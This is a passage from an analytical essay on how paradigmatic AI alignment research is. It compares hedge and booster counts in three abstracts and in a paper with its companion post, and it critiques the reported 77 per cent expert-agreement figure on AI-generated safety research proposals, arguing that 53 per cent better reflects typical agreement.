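Three abstracts are weak evidence about alignment writing. At the recent machine-learning average of 1.45 hedges per 1,000 words, three abstracts of this length would be expected to contain 0.8 hedges in total, and would have a 45 per cent chance of containing none. If alignment researchers hedged 50 per cent more, and hedges occur at random, a study would need about 300 abstracts from each field to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

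Jang and colleagues also counted seven assertive words: "demonstrate", "achieve", "outperform", "prove", "show", "establish" and "confirm". Forms of these words occur five times in the three abstracts, which is what the machine-learning average predicts. Only two of the five strengthen a claim:

- "show" in "we show how" (Gupta and colleagues), a booster
- "demonstrates" in "demonstrates instrument feasibility" (Navaie), a booster
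- "shown" in "a seed prompt shown in context" (Baig and colleagues), a description of the experiment
- "achieve" in "To achieve this" (Gupta and colleagues), a statement of purpose
- "demonstrating" in "demonstrating the absence of hazardous behaviours" (Navaie), a description of what safety research has to do

A program that did not require whole words would also find "prove" inside "improve" and "improves".

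A broader list of hedges would change the results a lot. Gupta and colleagues use "can" three times in their abstract, and counting it would give 24 hedges per 1,000 words, more than any field in Hyland's table. Baig and colleagues use "estimate" and "partly" once each, which would give 9.5 per 1,000 words, about the same as Hyland's physicists. Some lists might also include "argue", which occurs once in each of the other two abstracts, or "propose" and "proposed", which Navaie uses once each.

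The paper and post by Baig and colleagues allow a small test of genre. These counts use the ten-word list and leave out the abstract, captions, tables and figures:

| Version | Words | Matches | Genuine hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post | about 1,050 | "might" 2, "could" 2, "may" 1, "appear" 1, "suggest" 1 | 4 |
| Main text of the paper | about 3,000 | "suggest" 4, "might" 3, "may" 3, "appear" 3, "could" 1, "likely" 1, "indicate" 1 | 11 |

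The false matches in the post occur where it says that prompts "could motivate" a proposal, that proposals "may come from" different prompts, and that there is a limit on how often a proposal "can appear". In the paper, the false matches are all three uses of "appear", the only use of "indicate", and one "might" in a statement about what could have motivated a proposal.

Both versions have a little under 4 genuine hedges per 1,000 words. The post has more graphs for its length: two figures contain graphs, or 1.9 per 1,000 words, compared with four in the paper, or 1.3 per 1,000. Neither result fits the prediction that posts have fewer graphs and more hedges than papers. One pair is not enough to refute that prediction, especially with only four hedges in the post, but the gap between papers and posts may come mostly from their subjects. Baig and colleagues state that they used language models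 to help draft and edit text, so some of the wording may not be their own.

### What 77 per cent agreement measures

Baig and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence of agreement than graphs or hedges do. They estimate that experienced safety researchers match the test's labels 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But they chose the pairs of proposals so that agreement would be high.

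They first had a language model write 135 research proposals, based on questions it had mostly derived from proposals by human researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety then scored the proposals from 1 to 5, four to each proposal. After scoring alone, the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched another researcher's 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Afterwards, they matched 49 per cent of the time, so discussion did not increase agreement overall. Agreement reached 68 per cent only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

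For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92. To estimate how often other experts would agree with the first researcher, they took a score for each proposal from someone who had not discussed it with that researcher, and checked which proposal scored higher. These two scores often came from different people.

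The 77 per cent figure comes from the 85 pairs that could be checked this way. If those pairs were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 68 to 86 per cent, but the true interval is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs. A more common method, which compares only pairs where one other researcher scored both proposals, gives 83 per cent but covers just 50 pairs. The 77 per cent figure describes agreement about cases that one expert found clear, so 53 per cent is the better estimate for typical pairs.

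Even the lower figure does not show that alignment researchers disagree about almost everything. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17 per cent of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, and another 6 per cent because both found the text confusing. A commenter on *TASTE*, the LessWrong version of the post, calculated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which matches the procedure's 90 minutes of reading and 60 minutes of discussion for every 15 proposals. With more time, they might have agreed more often.

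Other disagreements were about the research itself. Different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalise caused 23 per cent, and differences over how to weigh a project's importance, novelty and chance of success caused another 21 per cent. These disagreements have more to do with paradigmaticness than with consensus about results. Two researchers could accept every published finding in alignment and still prefer different projects, but a shared framework should make it easier for them to agree on which problems are worth studying.

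The experiment also doesn't show whether alignment has less agreement than other fields. If Cole is right that consensus at the research frontier is equally low in every field, physicists who spent ten minutes on each of 135 physics proposals might also start near 53 per cent. Repeating the procedure with physicists and with machine-learning researchers outside safety would let researchers compare the fields. If all three groups published their reasons for each score, researchers could also test whether the group that agreed least used the most hedges.
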